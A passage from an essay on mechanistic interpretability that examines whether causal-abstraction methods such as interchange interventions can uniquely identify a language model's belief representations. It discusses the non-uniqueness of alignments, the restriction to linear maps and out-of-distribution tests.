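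The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That seems too strict, since a network can store the same variable twice, and GPT-2 has backup heads that can perform the same function as other heads. The problem is more serious when two different algorithms both fit. If one used *Belief* and the other computed the word directly from *Saw*, perfect IIA for both could not show whether the model represents what Sally believes.

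They also found that networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations for each, at least up to four operations. A network that performs more operations has less spare capacity to support alternative explanations. These are toy networks, but the result gives some support to the breadth condition. An account of a model's *Belief* variable that has to work for reports, actions and surprise should have fewer competitors than one that only has to work for "Where will she look?"

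### The circuit with an idle part

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and work out how much it matters using a small circuit for their task with two pairs of pictures. The obvious algorithm has a variable *B₁* for whether the first pair matches and a variable *B₂* for whether the second pair does. It answers "yes" if *B₁* and *B₂* have the same value.

In the alternative circuit, node *D₁* compares the first pair, but no node compares the second pair by itself. Instead, node *D₂* takes all four pictures as input and computes the final answer in a single step, and the output copies that answer.

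| First pair | Second pair | *D₁* | *D₂* and answer | Do *D₁* and *D₂* agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | yes | yes |
| match | differ | yes | no | no |
| differ | match | no | no | yes |
| differ | differ | no | yes | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. So if we redescribe the circuit with "*D₁* and *D₂* agree" standing for *B₂*, we recover the comparison that seemed to be missing. The redescription is reversible, so it loses no information.

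Suppose the first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is "no". In the obvious algorithm, setting *B₁* to "no" makes *B₁* and *B₂* agree, so the answer becomes "yes". In the alternative circuit, setting *D₁* to "no" does nothing, because *D₁* has no connection to the output. To get the predicted "yes", we also have to replace the mechanism of *D₂* so that it computes only whether the second pair differs.

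Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the alternative circuit does implement the obvious algorithm, in a minimal sense. With the redescription, we know how to produce every effect the algorithm predicts, and an interventionist has little reason to ask for more. But they do not think every true claim of this kind explains much.

I think the circuit is less of a problem for the causal-role requirement than for a general theory of computation. *D₁* carries the right information but plays no part in producing the answer, and the intervention works only by rebuilding another part of the circuit. *D₁* therefore fails the ordinary-operation condition, however we define "implement".

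### Maps that have to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation largely by how well it predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. They imagine a child who does the matching task with shapes and faces. If she solves it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness of faces at best, not sameness in general. Similarly, a map found on some inputs should keep working on others, which is unlikely if its variables have little to do with how the system works.

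They find it somewhat reassuring that the maps were hard to learn, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required interventions. This overstates the difficulty. The networks failed on one algorithm in the picture task, but Sutter and colleagues easily learned maps for others, including in untrained models.

One might also object that this makes belief attribution depend on what researchers want to predict. On the constitutive reading of the requirement, whether a model attributes a belief to Sally should not depend on anyone's interests. I don't find this objection decisive, because although researchers choose which new stories to test, once they have fixed the map, whether its predictions come true depends on how the model behaves.

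The new inputs do, however, have to differ in kind from the training examples. In the experiment with three pairs, the non-linear maps fitted both rules on held-out examples because those were of the same kind as the training examples.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict something more demanding, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The researchers applied distributed alignment search to questions in a familiar format to find linear directions for the variables in a hypothesised algorithm. They then changed the currency format, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

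For each new question, they took the model's values along those directions and copied them into its runs on several questions it had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm predicted, they took this as a sign that the model had processed the new question properly and would answer it correctly.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the changed currencies, the swapping method scored 0.86, while the best method based on the model's own confidence and a probe on the last token of the question both scored 0.63. Across five tasks with two alterations each, the swapping method did best in eight of the ten cases.

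This is good evidence that variables found by intervention can be informative about cases outside the original experiment. It does not show that non-linear maps would do worse, because Huang and colleagues did not test any. They also found that some early-layer features with high IIA were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

A similar test would work well for beliefs. Researchers could find a direction for *Belief* on ordinary Sally stories and use it to predict which altered stories the model will get wrong, such as the one about the mislabelled shoe box. A map that had only memorised the ordinary stories should not help predict these errors.

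### Principled or just convenient?

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. This restriction fits the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode information in directions, or in subspaces made up of several directions. If the hypothesis is true, linear maps are enough to find that information.

The case for allowing only linear maps is partly practical. Like linear probes, they find information in a form that the model's own components can easily use. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they relate brain activity to computational models. Linear maps have also worked for a wide range of variables, including those involved in arithmetic and in binding entities to their attributes.

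Another reason does not depend on how networks usually store information. A linear swap only adds something taken from the source story to something taken from the base story, so it cannot use a fact from one story to select something from the other. When the model answers "box" after a swap of *Saw*, something has to use the source story's *Saw* to select one of the places in the base story. The model's later layers must do this if the swap is linear, whereas a non-linear map could do it before those layers run.

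This is the best argument I can see for calling the restriction principled, but it is not conclusive. The later layers of an untrained network also combine their inputs in complicated ways, and a search may find directions that happen to exploit those combinations. Sutter and colleagues report that IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a linear map may perform part of the computation too.

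The linear representation hypothesis has exceptions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction encoded the symbol while its size encoded the symbol's position, so no fixed direction represented position. Reading the state of the board from a language model trained on Othello moves at first seemed to require a non-linear probe, but later work found a linear encoding. Language models also represent the days of the week in a circle, but this is less of a problem because a circle lies in a plane and researchers can swap the whole plane. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that plays a causal role and has a non-linear encoding.

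Theory does not yet settle whether to expect linear encoding. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out mathematically how training produces linear representations. Its results for purely linear networks also describe networks with one kind of smooth non-linear unit fairly well, but networks with ReLU units behave very differently. The answer may therefore depend on the type of network.

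Other work puts conditions on the map directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignments are not unique, and defines a network's representations using linear maps with a limit on how much they can stretch a vector. This makes the notion of representation manageable, but a definition cannot show that models have no other kind. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention, yet this may not tell us where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires each to have its own separate block of the network.

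Restricting the map to linear functions is partly principled and partly a bet that the model encodes the variable linearly. The restriction makes a high IIA more informative, because a linear map has less freedom to fit the data, but it makes a low IIA less informative, because the model may encode the variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. If a linear search for *Belief* fails, we should not conclude that the model has no such state.

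### How exposed the belief studies are

The theorem largely does not apply to the main belief studies. Prakash and colleagues swapped whole vectors and Sahin and colleagues patched attention heads, both without a learned map that could have memorised the right answers. Prakash and colleagues did train a mask for their smaller swaps, but it could only select from fixed directions, which left little room for memorising.

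The objection that any network can satisfy causal abstraction applies somewhat more strongly to Steele and colleagues because they searched for their directions, though the search was linear and their erasure tests provide separate evidence. Repeating the search on untrained copies of the models, and testing the directions on colours and names left out of the search, would show how much of the effect the search can produce by itself.

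Restricting the map does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raise, because we still cannot choose between algorithms that predict the same answers. In the restaurant stories, a record of who filled which container often predicts the same answers as a record of beliefs.
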